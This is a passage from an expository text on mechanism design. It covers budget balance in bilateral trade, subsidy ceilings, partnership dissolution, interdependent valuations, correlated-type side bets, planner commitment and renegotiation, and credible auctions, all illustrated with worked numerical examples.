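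A planner who cannot pay the subsidy has to give up some worthwhile trades. With the same distributions, suppose the buyer and seller trade only if v is at least c + 1/4. The buyer pays c + 1/4 and the seller receives v − 1/4. Neither can influence their own price, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. The planner pays out v − c − 1/2 on each trade, making a profit when the gain from trade is below 1/2 and a loss when it is above, and these amounts average to zero.

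The expected gain from trade is now 9/64, about 84 percent of the efficient 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism that meets the other conditions can do better. A simple bargaining game can do equally well while balancing the budget every time. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) found an equilibrium of this game in which both sides shade their offers and trade exactly when the gain is at least 1/4.

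If the planner wants dominant strategies, an exactly balanced budget and a guarantee that nobody ever loses, it can essentially only post a price and let the buyer and seller decide whether to accept it. The best price here is 1/2, which gives an expected gain from trade of 1/8.

Balancing the budget takes a smaller loss of efficiency when many people want an item that none of them individually owns. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara inherit the lot together and value it at 50, 30 and 15. They could draw one name at random, hold a second-price auction between the other two, and give the proceeds to the person whose name was drawn. Nobody gains by lying, and all the money stays with the heirs. Ann gets the lot unless her own name is drawn, in which case Ben gets it, so the expected value to the winner is (50 + 50 + 30)/3, or about 43. The efficient Bailey–Cavallo auction always gives Ann the lot,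 but 10 of her payment can't be returned to the heirs, which leaves them with 50 − 10 = 40.

This procedure goes back to Green and Laffont. Mishra and Sharma (2018), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, study a larger class of rules, in which each person's chance of getting the item depends only on how their value ranks. With three people, truthful and balanced transfers that treat everyone alike exist exactly when the highest- and lowest-ranked people's chances add up to twice the middle person's chance. The middle person's chance is then at most 1/3, so the highest-ranked person's chance is at most 2/3, which the random draw achieves.

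The random draw remains the best rule in this class for up to eight people. For nine or more, Mishra and Sharma find a better rule, which gives the item to the person with the highest value with probability 95 percent for ten people and 99.4 percent for fourteen. Nobody ends up worse off than without the item. They do not know whether a more complicated rule could do better, but for large groups little improvement is possible.

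### Putting a ceiling on the subsidy

A public agency may be able to afford an average subsidy of 1/6 but not the worst case. The VCG mechanism costs the agency a dollar when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, look for the efficient mechanism with the smallest possible worst-case deficit. They keep truth-telling a dominant strategy but require only that each trader expects no loss, given their own value or cost.

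Their solution for one buyer and one seller starts from the price that would equate supply and demand in a market with a great many such traders, which is 1/2 in the example. In addition to the VCG payments, the buyer pays

(1/2 − c)⁺ − 1/8

and the seller pays

(v − 1/2)⁺ − 1/8

where ⁺ means that a negative amount counts as zero. Each charge depends only on the other trader's report, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. A buyer pays more when the seller turns out to have a low cost, and gets some money when the seller's cost is high. Both charges average zero, so the expected deficit is still 1/6. The actual deficit is now

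(v − c)⁺ − (1/2 − c)⁺ − (v − 1/2)⁺ + 1/4

It cannot exceed 1/4, because the gain from a trade is at most what the buyer would gain by buying at 1/2 plus what the seller would gain by selling at 1/2.

| Value | Cost | Trade? | VCG deficit | Deficit with the extra charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | No | 0 | −0.15 |

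No efficient mechanism of this kind has a lower ceiling. If high-value buyers always met low-cost sellers, so that v + c = 1, each trader's own distribution would be unchanged, and the extra charges would still average at most zero. But the average gain from trade would rise to 1/4, so the average deficit would be at least 1/4, and some combination of value and cost must produce a deficit at least that large. The real buyer and seller are independent, but that combination can still occur, so the ceiling has to cover it. Le and colleagues show that, in general, the lowest possible ceiling for one buyer and one seller equals the largest average gain that any matching of their types could create.

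The extra charges shift some of the planner's risk to the traders. In the table's second row, the seller receives 0.90 and pays an extra 0.275, which leaves 0.625 for an item that cost 0.70 to give up. Under VCG transfers, a truthful trader never takes a loss. But the ceiling also limits collusion. Under VCG, a buyer and seller could agree to report a value of 1 and a cost of 0, and split a dollar of the planner's money. With the extra charges, no pair of reports can cost the planner more than 25 cents.

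With two buyers and one seller, the worst case falls from 1 with VCG to 1/3 with similar charges, and to about 0.24 with the best possible charges. The best charges follow a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, and Le and colleagues doubt that a real institution could easily use them. Two simpler rules bring the worst case down to 1/4.

In large markets, the ceiling approaches the average deficit. With n buyers and n sellers whose values and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between them is about 1/(4√(πn)). The gap shrinks exponentially as n grows if the median buyer's value differs from the median seller's cost. The average deficit does not disappear. In the evenly spread case, it approaches 1/4 for the whole market, while the number of trades keeps growing.

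### Knowing the size of the surplus

A planner could also avoid the deficit by knowing something about the agents in advance. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) studies groups choosing between the status quo and an alternative that some members may dislike. Green and Laffont had shown that, with unrestricted valuations, no mechanism combines efficiency, dominant strategies, participation and no deficit. Nakamura shows that a mechanism can combine all four if the planner knows roughly how large the surplus is.

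Let the surplus S be the largest total gain over the status quo, and let r be the planner's estimate of S. The group changes the status quo only if the reported surplus is at least (n − 1)r/n. If it does, each agent receives the others' total valuation of the chosen alternative minus (n − 1)r/n, and so gains S − (n − 1)r/n.

Suppose two landowners are in a dispute over a boundary. The best settlement is worth 70 dollars to one of them and −10 to the other, so the surplus is 60. The outcome depends on the planner's estimate:

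| Estimate r | Surplus needed | Result | Gain per owner | Left for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | Settlement | 35 | −10 |
| 60 | 30 | Settlement | 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | Settlement | 20 | 20 |
| 130 | 65 | No settlement | 0 | 0 |

An estimate that is too low causes a deficit, and one that is far too high blocks a worthwhile settlement. Neither mistake gives anyone a reason to lie or leaves anyone worse off than the status quo. The mechanism is efficient and has no deficit when the true surplus is either zero or between (n − 1)r/n and r. That range runs from half the estimate to the full estimate with two owners, and from nine-tenths of the estimate to the full estimate with ten.

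The range is narrow for large groups because Groves transfers give every agent an extra dollar for each extra dollar of surplus. With n agents, their total gain rises by n dollars when only one more dollar is available. The formula therefore works only when the surplus is high enough for agents to participate and low enough to stay within the budget. Nakamura proves that widening any of these ranges makes the four requirements incompatible again. The planner must know the exact surplus to balance the budget exactly, and with at least three options, the result fails if the set of cases covered by an estimate is enlarged at all.

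Nakamura takes the estimate as given. It can't come from the reports that set the transfers, because agents would then have a reason to influence it. He suggests that a mediator in a farm boundary dispute could use land records and crop yields. A mediator who is unsure and worried about a deficit would choose a high estimate, which would leave the farmers less of the gain and might prevent a settlement.

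### Dissolving a partnership

The impossibility for a buyer and a seller depends on one of them owning the whole item at the start. Suppose instead that two partners jointly own a company and want it to go to whoever values it more. The first owns a share r, and each partner's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Under the expected-externality mechanism, a partner with value t expects to end up with t²/2 + 1/6. Keeping the share would be worth rt. The difference is smallest for a partner whose value happens to equal r, where it is 1/6 − r²/2. For the other partner, the smallest difference is 1/6 − (1 − r)²/2. A fixed payment from one partner to the other can make up for a shortfall on one side, so both will take part if the two amounts add up to at least zero:

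1/3 − [r² + (1 − r)²]/2 ≥ 0

This holds when each partner owns at least about 21 percent. With equal shares, the sum is 1/12. If one partner owns everything, the sum is −1/6, and the shortfall equals the subsidy that the buyer and seller needed.

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that, for any number of partners whose values all come from the same distribution, equal shares always allow an efficient dissolution with a balanced budget, while very unequal shares may not. *Ex Post Efficiency and Individual Rationality in Incentive Compatible Trading Mechanisms* (Lundgren, 1988) shows that a group trading a good can generally trade it efficiently from some set of initial holdings. A seller has a reason to overstate the item's value, and a buyer has a reason to understate it. A partner with a middling value and half the company doesn't know whether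 they will buy or sell, so the planner has to pay less to keep them honest.

This mechanism is truthful only on average. Jagadeesan and Tordjman (2025), in *Ex Ante Individually Rational Trade*, restore dominant strategies by having people sign up before they learn their values. Partners whose values come from the same distribution can then dissolve the partnership efficiently without a deficit, whatever their shares. A buyer and a seller can also trade efficiently without a deficit if the median buyer's value is at least the median seller's cost. Le and colleagues show that, for a buyer and a seller, a mechanism without a deficit exists exactly when twice the expected gain from trade is at least the lowest ceiling on the subsidy. With values and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, twice the expected gain is 1/3 and the ceiling is 1/4, so the planner always has at least 1/12 left over. For a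 public good, it is enough that the expected values add up to at least the cost.

Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, study a buyer who learns their value before the seller learns their cost. With private values, efficient trade is possible with an exactly balanced budget. The seller has to agree before knowing their cost, but the buyer can refuse after learning their value.

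Early agreement helps only if people cannot back out later. In the evenly spread case, both traders pay 1/6 more than they would if they could wait. A seller who then learns that their cost is 1 will never trade and expects to lose 1/6 by staying in.

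## When one agent's information changes another's value

Groves transfers rely on private values, which many of the things that governments sell do not have. A company that has drilled a test well knows something about how much oil lies under a field, and its rivals would change their bids if they knew it too. Values are then *interdependent*. Agent i's valuation becomes v_i(x0, t), which depends on the whole type profile and not only on t_i. (An agent can also change the others' values by mentioning a possibility that they had not thought of.)

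An efficient outcome still maximizes the sum of the valuations, but Groves transfers no longer ensure that agents report truthfully, as the case of Cara and the flood survey showed. The planner uses each agent's report to calculate the outcome's value to the others, so an agent can raise its transfer with a report that overstates that value.

### When the wrong agent wants the item more

Suppose two agents could get an item, and only agent 1 has information about it. Agent 1's type is a number s between 0 and 10. The item is worth s to agent 1 and 2s − 5 to agent 2.

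| s | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Agent 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 8 | 8 | 11 | Agent 2 |

With a Groves transfer, agent 1 receives agent 2's value whenever agent 2 gets the item. If agent 1 reports 10, the planner calculates agent 2's value as 2 × 10 − 5 = 15, gives agent 2 the item and pays $15 to agent 1. No other report earns agent 1 as much, so it reports 10 whatever its information is.

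No other transfer works either. As in a sale to one buyer, the planner can set only a single price, which here is a bonus for giving up the item. An agent with s = 4 should keep the item, so the bonus can be at most 4, but an agent with s = 6 should give it up, so the bonus must be at least 6. The low types gain the most from giving up the item for a bonus, yet they are the ones who should keep it.

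If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the efficient rule has an average surplus of 6.25. The best truthful rule has an average surplus of 5.625. It gives the item to agent 2 when s is above 2.5 and to nobody otherwise. Agent 1 gains nothing whatever it reports, so the planner has to rely on it to report honestly when it has no reason to lie.

In *Efficient Auctions*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2000) give an example in which two oil drillers compete for a field. Oil sells for 4 per unit. The first driller has a fixed cost of 1 and pays 2 for each unit it extracts, while the second has a fixed cost of 2 and pays 1 per unit. A field with s units is therefore worth 2s − 1 to the first driller and 3s − 2 to the second. Only the first has tested the field. If it finds more than one unit, the second driller should get the field, but the field's value to the first driller also rises with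 the amount of oil it finds.

### Single crossing

The example fails because agent 1's information matters more to agent 2 than to agent 1. The *single-crossing condition* rules this out. Writing v_i for the item's value to agent i, it requires

∂v_i/∂t_i > ∂v_j/∂t_i

wherever agents i and j are tied for the highest value. As an agent's type rises, its own value must then overtake the other's and not fall behind. Private values always meet the condition, because the right side is zero.

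Suppose the item is worth (s + 5)/2 to agent 2. The values are still equal at s = 5, but agent 1 should now get the item when s is above 5, and a price of 5 achieves this. The usual Clarke charge would not, because it would equal agent 2's value calculated from agent 1's report. If s were 8, agent 1 would report just over 5 to avoid paying 6.50.

In the generalized Vickrey auction, the winner pays what it would value the item at if it had the lowest type that still wins. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have types t_1 and t_2, and value the item at t_1 + t_2/2 and t_2 + t_1/2. If t_1 = 8 and t_2 = 6, the values are 11 and 10, so agent 1 wins. With t_1 = 6 it would have tied and valued the item at 9, so it pays 9. Agent 1 can't change this price, and it gains from winning exactly when its type is above 6.

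Honest reports form an *ex post equilibrium* here, in which truth-telling is best for each agent whatever the others' types are, as long as the others are honest. As in the dominant-strategy case, agents need no beliefs about how likely each type is. But truth-telling is not a dominant strategy, because if agent 2 reports 7.8 instead of 6, the price rises to 11.70, and an honest agent 1 pays this for an item worth 11.

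To run this auction, the planner has to know how each agent's information affects the others' values. Dasgupta and Maskin remove this requirement by letting each agent submit a bid that depends on the other agent's value. In the example, agent 1 bids 6 plus half of agent 2's value, and agent 2 bids 4.5 plus half of agent 1's. The only values that fit both bids are 11 for agent 1 and 10 for agent 2. The planner sets the price at 9, because if agent 1's value were 9, agent 2's bid would also be 9. The agents still need to understand how their values are related.

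With only two buyers, an ordinary second-price auction would also be efficient. Each buyer would bid what the item would be worth to it if the other buyer had the same type, so the bids would be 12 and 9. With three buyers, the auction can be inefficient, because one buyer's information can determine which of the other two has the higher value, and neither of those two can make a single sealed bid depend on that information.

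Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, point out that the generalized auction has many other equilibria, most of them inefficient. If types run from 0 to 10, agent 2 could always report 10 and agent 1 always 0. Agent 2 would then always get the item for free, and agent 1 could not win it at a price worth paying. With two bidders, single crossing is enough to rule out such outcomes if bidders repeatedly discard strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another remaining strategy. With more bidders, this requires a stronger condition. In a symmetric example where the item is worth a bidder's own type plus a fraction *a* of each rival's type, single crossing requires only that *a* be below 1, but with three bidders the elimination argument requires *a* to be below 1/2.

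### Information with more than one part

Single crossing assumes that one number describes each agent's type. Suppose instead that two drillers bid for a field with an eastern and a western half. Driller 1 knows its cost c_1 and the amount of oil q_1 in the east, and driller 2 knows its cost c_2 and the amount q_2 in the west. The field is worth q_1 + q_2 − c_i to driller i, so the driller with the lower cost should get it.

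If driller 2's cost is 12, driller 1 should win with an oil estimate of 20 and a cost of 10, but not with an estimate of 25 and a cost of 15. The field is worth 10 + q_2 to driller 1 in both cases, so it faces the same decision and has no reason to bid differently. Assuming that bidders who face the same decision act alike, Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that no auction can be efficient here when the drillers' information is independent. They recommend running the generalized auction on the single number q_i − c_i, which in a broad class of cases gives the most efficient result that incentives allow.

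*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu 1998; published in *Econometrica* in 2001) shows that efficiency is generally still impossible to achieve when each agent's information is one number for each outcome, even though the planner can set one transfer for each outcome. Suppose that only Ann has seen the plans for the park and the library, and she knows they are worth p and l to her. Ben would also value the park at p but has no use for a library. The planner should choose the park if 2p is greater than l.

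At p = 10 and l = 20, the two buildings are tied. Ann has to be indifferent between them, since otherwise she would misreport when the plans were slightly different. She prefers the library by 10 dollars, so the planner has to pay her 10 dollars more if the town builds the park. At p = 20 and l = 40, the buildings are tied again, but now the planner has to pay her 20 dollars more for the park. The planner can choose only one difference in payment. If it chooses 15 dollars, Ann will get the park built when p = 10 and l = 22, although the library is worth more in total.

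The problem would disappear if Ben valued the library at l, because the town and Ann would then always agree. In general, efficiency requires Ann's information to affect the two buildings' total values in the same ratio as it affects her own values for them. Private values satisfy this condition, but if the strengths of these effects were drawn at random, it would hold with probability zero.

The theorem is strong because it requires only that truth-telling be each agent's best choice on average over the others' types, and it imposes no budget or participation constraints. It assumes that each agent's type varies continuously and is independent of the others' types. Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence their most restrictive assumption, though it doesn't matter when only Ann is informed. Their model also assumes that valuations are linear, but the same problem arises with other continuous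 valuations.

The theorem does not show how much surplus the planner loses. In a case like that of the drillers, even a very weak dependence on a rival's information rules out full efficiency. But a planner who ignored that dependence and ran an ordinary second-price auction would choose the wrong winner only when the two values were almost equal.

### Truthful whatever the others know

A planner who gives up on efficiency might still want a rule under which truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove that when types have several parts and values are interdependent, for almost all valuation functions the only such rules without lotteries are those that always choose the same outcome.

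Suppose Ann and Ben both have information about the park and the library. Given Ben's reports, the difference between Ann's transfers for the two projects is fixed, so wherever the rule switches between them, the difference between her values for them must offset that difference in transfers. The same must be true of Ben given Ann's reports. One boundary has to meet both conditions, and with interdependent values this is possible only if the two valuation functions are related in a particular way.

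Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, replies that the theorem does not cover ordinary auctions, because it assumes that for every pair of outcomes, at least two agents care which one the planner chooses. In an ordinary auction, losing bidders don't care whether a rival gets the item or the seller keeps it, so that rival is the only bidder who cares.

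Under his mechanism, the planner uses this freedom to keep the item when the two highest values are close. Suppose the two drillers' oil estimates can be anything from 0 to 30 and their costs anything from 0 to 20. The planner offers driller 1 the field at a price of 30 + q_2 − c_2, which is what the field would be worth to driller 2 if the east held as much oil as possible. The planner makes driller 2 a similar offer.

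| | q_1 | c_1 | Value to driller 1 | Value to driller 2 | Price for driller 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values far apart | 28 | 5 | 38 | 31 | 33 | Driller 1 buys |
| Values close | 20 | 10 | 25 | 23 | 33 | No sale |

In both rows, q_2 is 15 and c_2 is 12. The buyer always has the lower cost, but the planner will often keep a valuable field. An auction based on q_i − c_i would sell it, but the bidders would need to know how much oil usually goes with each value of q_i − c_i.

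Without transfers, the planner can implement even less. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, find that ex post implementation without transfers or lotteries is impossible unless values are almost private or almost the same for everyone.

### Paying after the outcome

The impossibility results assume that transfers depend only on what agents report about their types. In 2004, Claudio Mezzetti showed that the planner can do better by choosing the outcome first and settling the transfers later, once agents have found out what the outcome is worth to them:

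1. Agents report their types, and the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total value according to those reports.
2. Each agent experiences the outcome and observes its own payoff.
3. Agents report these payoffs, and the planner pays each agent the sum of the others' reported payoffs, plus a term that the agent can't influence.

The item is worth s to agent 1 and 2s − 5 to agent 2. If s is 3 and agent 1 claims it is 10, agent 2 gets the item, finds that it is worth only 1 and reports this. Agent 1 then receives 1 dollar instead of an item worth 3. If s is 8, agent 1 gets 11 dollars by reporting honestly and would get a value of only 8 by keeping the item. As in the original Groves argument, agent 1's payoff equals the surplus, because the transfer now reflects agent 2's actual value. This holds however many parts the types have. The planner no longer has to infer agent 2's value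 from agent 1's report.

The third step is the weak point. Agent 2's report affects only agent 1's transfer, so agent 2 gets the same whether it reports 11, 0 or 1,000, and has no incentive to be honest. Honesty is more secure in a second-price auction, where misreporting can leave a bidder worse off, depending on the others' bids. Here a grudge could be enough to make agent 2 report 0, and agent 1 would keep the item if it expected this. A small bribe might lead agent 2 to report 1,000 at the planner's expense.

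One reply is that people who gain nothing by lying will usually tell the truth, and that even a slight preference for honesty is enough. This is more convincing for residents answering a survey about their library than for rival companies that can make side deals. Dasgupta and Maskin's auction shares this problem with Mezzetti's mechanism. When several sets of values fit the bids, buyers have to pick the true one, and those who know they will lose have no strict reason to do so. Dasgupta and Maskin say that a more complicated version of their auction could give them a strict reason.

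The planner could also use the first reports to check the second. If agent 1 has reported 8, agent 2 should find the item worth 11, and the planner could fine agent 2 for reporting anything else. Agent 2 would then have a strict reason to be honest whenever agent 1 had been honest. But if agent 1 had reported 10 when s was 3, agent 2 would avoid the fine by reporting 15, and agent 1 would receive 15 dollars.

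A better solution is to measure the outcome, for example with a meter on the oil well. Dasgupta and Maskin's impossibility result for the first pair of drillers assumes that nobody can measure the oil in the ground and that only the winner sees how much comes out. Measurement doesn't help with a library, because only Ben can tell what he gets from it, and he may need years to find out. Later work, such as *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, studies transfers of this kind when decisions are spread over time.

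### Betting on what the others will report

The planner has another option if agents' types are correlated, so that each agent can infer something about the others' information from its own. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that the planner can then use side bets to make agents report truthfully.

Suppose two companies each have either good or bad news about an oil field. A company with good news thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other also has good news, and a company with bad news thinks the chance is 40 percent. Any company that reports good news has to accept a bet in which it wins 20 dollars if the other reports good news and loses 30 if not. A company that honestly reports good news breaks even on average, since 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. A company that has bad news but reports good news loses 10 dollars on average. Larger stakes can outweigh any gain from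 lying, so the planner can make truth-telling best on average for any outcome function, including an efficient one.

The method works only if no type's beliefs about the others are a mixture of the beliefs of other types. The bets also have to get larger as the correlation weakens. If the probabilities were 51 and 49 percent, a bet that cost liars 10 dollars on average would have to pay 245 dollars for a win and take 255 for a loss. Jehiel and Moldovanu object that such mechanisms are not very intuitive and may need unlimited transfers. The companies also have to be indifferent to risk and able to pay, and the planner has to know the probabilities. A company that thought the chance was 55 percent when the planner assumed 60 would expect to lose money by being honest.

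Someone also has to take the other side of the bets. If one company received the other's losses, it could profit by misreporting its own news to make the other look dishonest. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, give a further condition under which the budget can balance exactly while everyone still expects to gain by taking part. The condition is that whenever the pattern of reports differs from what honesty would produce, at least one agent could not have caused the difference by lying alone. The planner can then pay the money to agents who could not be responsible. With at least three agents, almost all probability distributions meet both this condition and Crémer and McLean's, provided no agent has more possible types than there are combinations of the others' types.

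These results avoid the conflict between efficiency, participation and a balanced budget that the buyer and seller faced, because that conflict depended on independent types. But Kosenok and Severinov assume that each type of an agent has different beliefs about the other agents. They consider this reasonable for mining companies, whose geological data affect both what they expect to earn and what they expect rivals to know. The assumption would fail if two companies valued a field differently only because their costs differed, and they could infer nothing about their rivals from those costs.

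The bets are easier to accept when the others already know most of what an agent knows. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* shows that a modified Vickrey auction with payments to the bidders is efficient under general conditions when the bidders' information is correlated. These payments can be very small if each bidder's information adds little to what the others know.

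## What the planner has to promise

Every transfer described so far works only if the agents expect the planner to carry it out. The planner announces the rules before it reads the agents' reports, and after reading them it may prefer to do something else. An agent who foresees this will base its report on what the planner is likely to do rather than on the announced rules.

Ann has reported 50 for the park and 10 for the library, so the planner knows she would pay up to 40 to have the park instead of the library, but her Clarke transfer charges her only 35. If the town is short of money and the planner can revise the charge after reading the reports, he could ask for 39. If Ann expects this, she should report less than 50. A report of 46 would still make the park win, and the planner would then believe she would pay no more than 36. But she has to guess what Ben and Cara will report. If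 she guesses badly and reports 41, the library wins by 55 to 51 and the town gets the wrong building. Ann is like a bidder in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the price a winner pays rises with her own bid.

### Planners who can promise only part of the future

According to the revelation principle, a planner loses nothing by asking agents for their types. In the argument, the planner plays each agent's strategy on the agent's behalf, and agents can accept the arrangement only if the planner does nothing else with what it learns.

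Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, studied a planner who faces one agent and can't fully commit to the outcome. They found that the planner can still ask for the agent's type and that honesty is one of the agent's best strategies, though the agent may not always be honest.

Suppose a buyer needs the same service this year and next. The service is worth either 10 or 20 dollars a year to the buyer, with equal odds, and the seller can fix this year's price but can't promise next year's. A buyer who admits this year that the service is worth 20 will face a price of 20 next year, so they have a reason to claim 10. If such buyers lie some of the time, the seller learns something from the reports but can't be sure that a buyer who claims 10 is telling the truth.

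Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, make the amount that the planner learns part of the design. The buyer reports honestly to a device, such as a computer program, which sets this year's terms and tells the seller only how likely it is that the service is worth 20 to the buyer. If the odds are even, charging 20 next year would bring in 10 dollars on average, no more than a price of 10 brings in for certain, so the seller has no reason to raise the price. Doval and Skreta prove that a planner facing one informed agent needs to consider only devices of this kind. The planner has to keep the agent truthful and willing to take part, and also has to choose next steps that it will still want to take, whatever the device reveals.

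The problem is harder in a town with three informed residents. Bester and Strausz, in the working paper *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, indicate that their result does not extend to several agents. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, show that transfers can restore the result in the setting Bester and Strausz studied, but not if two or more agents have private information.

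### The building and the money

A planner who wants the largest surplus has less to promise than this suggests. If everyone has reported truthfully, the park has the highest total value, so the planner would still choose it if it were free to start again after seeing the reports. The residents can't all gain by overturning the choice either, because Ben and Cara together would not pay Ann enough for her to give up the park.

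The money is different. Here is what planners with different aims would do after truthful reports, if they could move money as they liked:

| What the planner cares about | Building | Ann's 35 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The surplus alone | Park | Indifferent |
| Revenue | Park, since switching to the library would bring in at most 35 | Raise the charge to just under 40 |
| The residents' utility, leaving out the town's budget | Park | Give it back |
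| Ben above all | Park | Give it to Ben |

All four build the park, but only the first has no reason to tamper with the transfers.

A planner who gives up surplus on purpose has to commit to the outcome too. In the earlier example, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4, because nobody will pay the subsidy that efficient trade requires. If the value is 0.8 and the cost 0.7, they report honestly and the planner tells them not to trade, but they could share a gain of 0.1 by trading anyway. Traders who expect to be able to do this will report differently in the first place. The planner who charges 50 dollars for a good that costs 25 to make, to share the profit with everyone, has a similar problem. After the sale, people who value the good at 40 still don't have it, and selling it to them at 30 would benefit everyone involved. If buyers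 expect a later sale, fewer of them will pay 50.

Vartiainen (2013), in *Mechanism design without commitment*, asks what a planner can achieve if it can freely rewrite the rules any number of times. Any new rules must also be ones that the planner would not want to rewrite. In his model the planner still controls how much the reports reveal, and this is enough to carry out the best feasible trading rule between a buyer and a seller. When the traders hear that there will be no trade, they should think it possible that both values are high, that both are low, or that the buyer's is high and the seller's low. Only in the last case could they gain by trading. A new mechanism could pick out that case only by promising no trade in the other two, and the traders can't rely on such a promise.

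### Why the planner can't simply give the money back

If the residents expect the town to refund Ann's 35 dollars in equal shares, they will report differently. The refund still looks harmless once the reports are in and the town has chosen the park, and everyone would like some of the money.

If everyone reports honestly, Ann pays 35 and each resident gets back about 11.67. Suppose Ben reports 34.90 for the library instead of 30. The park still wins, by 60 to 59.90, but Ann's charge rises to 39.90 and each refund rises to 13.30, so Ben gains about 1.63 dollars by lying. If the planner gave him the whole charge because he is poor, he would gain 4.90.

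Cara would also gain about 1.63 if she alone reported 19.90 for the library. But if she and Ben both exaggerate, the library wins by 64.80 to 60. Ben then pays 30.10, Cara pays 5.10, and each resident gets back about 11.73. After the refunds, Ben and Cara are each a few cents worse off than if everyone had been honest, and Ann is about 4.93 worse off. Together the residents lose 5 dollars, the amount by which the park's total value exceeds the library's.

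The 35 dollars are therefore useful only if the residents believe that any refund they get will not depend on their own reports. The Bailey–Cavallo refunds meet this condition, but they are always zero for the park and the library.

The literature on renegotiation supports and extends this reasoning. *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2013) considers agents who can replace a mechanism's result with any other they all accept, and a planner who doesn't know how they will bargain. It counts an outcome as efficient only if the transfers also sum to zero. By this test, the park with Ann's 35 dollars leaving town is not efficient, because all three residents would prefer the park with the money shared out and would ask for the refund even if the planner didn't think of it.

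Renegotiation can also undermine honesty when the announced result is efficient. In one of Neeman and Pavlov's examples, a good is worth 1 to a seller and either 0 or 2 to a buyer, and both know which. The buyer reports a value, and they trade if the report is 2. Any price between 0 and 2 makes honesty a dominant strategy, because no buyer's value lies in between. But if the price is 1.50, a buyer who values the good at 2 can report 0 and, after the mechanism ends without a trade, offer the seller 1.20. The seller gains 0.20 by accepting, and the buyer saves 0.30. If the price is below 1, a buyer who values the good at 0 can buy it and sell it back at a profit. Only a price of exactly 1, the Groves price, removes both opportunities. A planner can use gaps between types to charge other prices only if it can stop the agents from dealing with each other afterwards.

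With independent private values, Neeman and Pavlov prove that a mechanism survives renegotiation if it is efficient, its budget balances exactly, and each agent's expected transfer matches a Groves transfer. The expected-externality mechanism meets these conditions. An agent's lie doesn't change the total the others expect to get, so it can't weaken their position before bargaining starts, and the efficient choice leaves no extra surplus to capture. Other mechanisms can survive too, but only if the agents remain unsure of each other's types after the mechanism ends.

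How much later deals threaten efficiency depends on the auction format. Neeman and Pavlov cite a first-price auction between one bidder who wants the item and another who has no use for it. Without resale, both bid zero and the first bidder gets the item. With resale, the second bidder has a reason to bid, because he could sell the item to the first, and the equilibrium is no longer efficient. In a Vickrey auction, honest bidding remains an equilibrium even if the bidders can resell to each other.

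A planner could strengthen the promise not to refund the money by giving it to somebody else, such as a neighboring town, which would then have to agree to any refund. But that town would gain 4.90 dollars from Ben's false report and could pay him to make it. Fines raise a similar issue. With three informed agents, the planner can ask two of them for the facts, fine both if they disagree, and give the fines to the third. If there are only two, they will agree to cancel a fine that hurts both. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, therefore require that a renegotiation-proof contract between two parties balance the budget, and they let documents or other hard evidence partly replace fines.

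### A seller who invents a bid

So far the agents have been able to see whether the planner kept its promise, but in many auctions they can't. Suppose the town sells the lot by a sealed-bid second-price auction, in which Ann bids 50 and Ben bids 30. The town can tell Ann that the second-highest bid was 49 and charge her 49 instead of 30, and she has no way of knowing that nobody bid 49.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study auctions in which each bidder communicates privately with the auctioneer. They call a deviation by the auctioneer *safe* if every bidder could have seen the same thing in an honest auction with different rivals. A mechanism is *credible* if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. They report that an auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the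 next bid was much lower, and that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made.

They then ask which auctions a seller who wants as much revenue as possible can run credibly. In their basic model, bidders have independent private values drawn from the same distribution, only the winner pays, and the auction is one that maximizes revenue. Such an auction can have two of the following properties but never all three:

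| | Bidders bid only once | Honest bidding is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price auction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

If bidders bid only once and the winner's payment depends on the other bids, the seller can pretend that those bids were higher. To prevent this, the payment must depend only on the winner's own bid, which gives bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. In an ascending auction, the seller can still invent a rival, but the real bidder may drop out before the seller stops. If the seller has set the reserve price (the lowest price it will accept) at the level that maximizes revenue, the risk is not worth taking.

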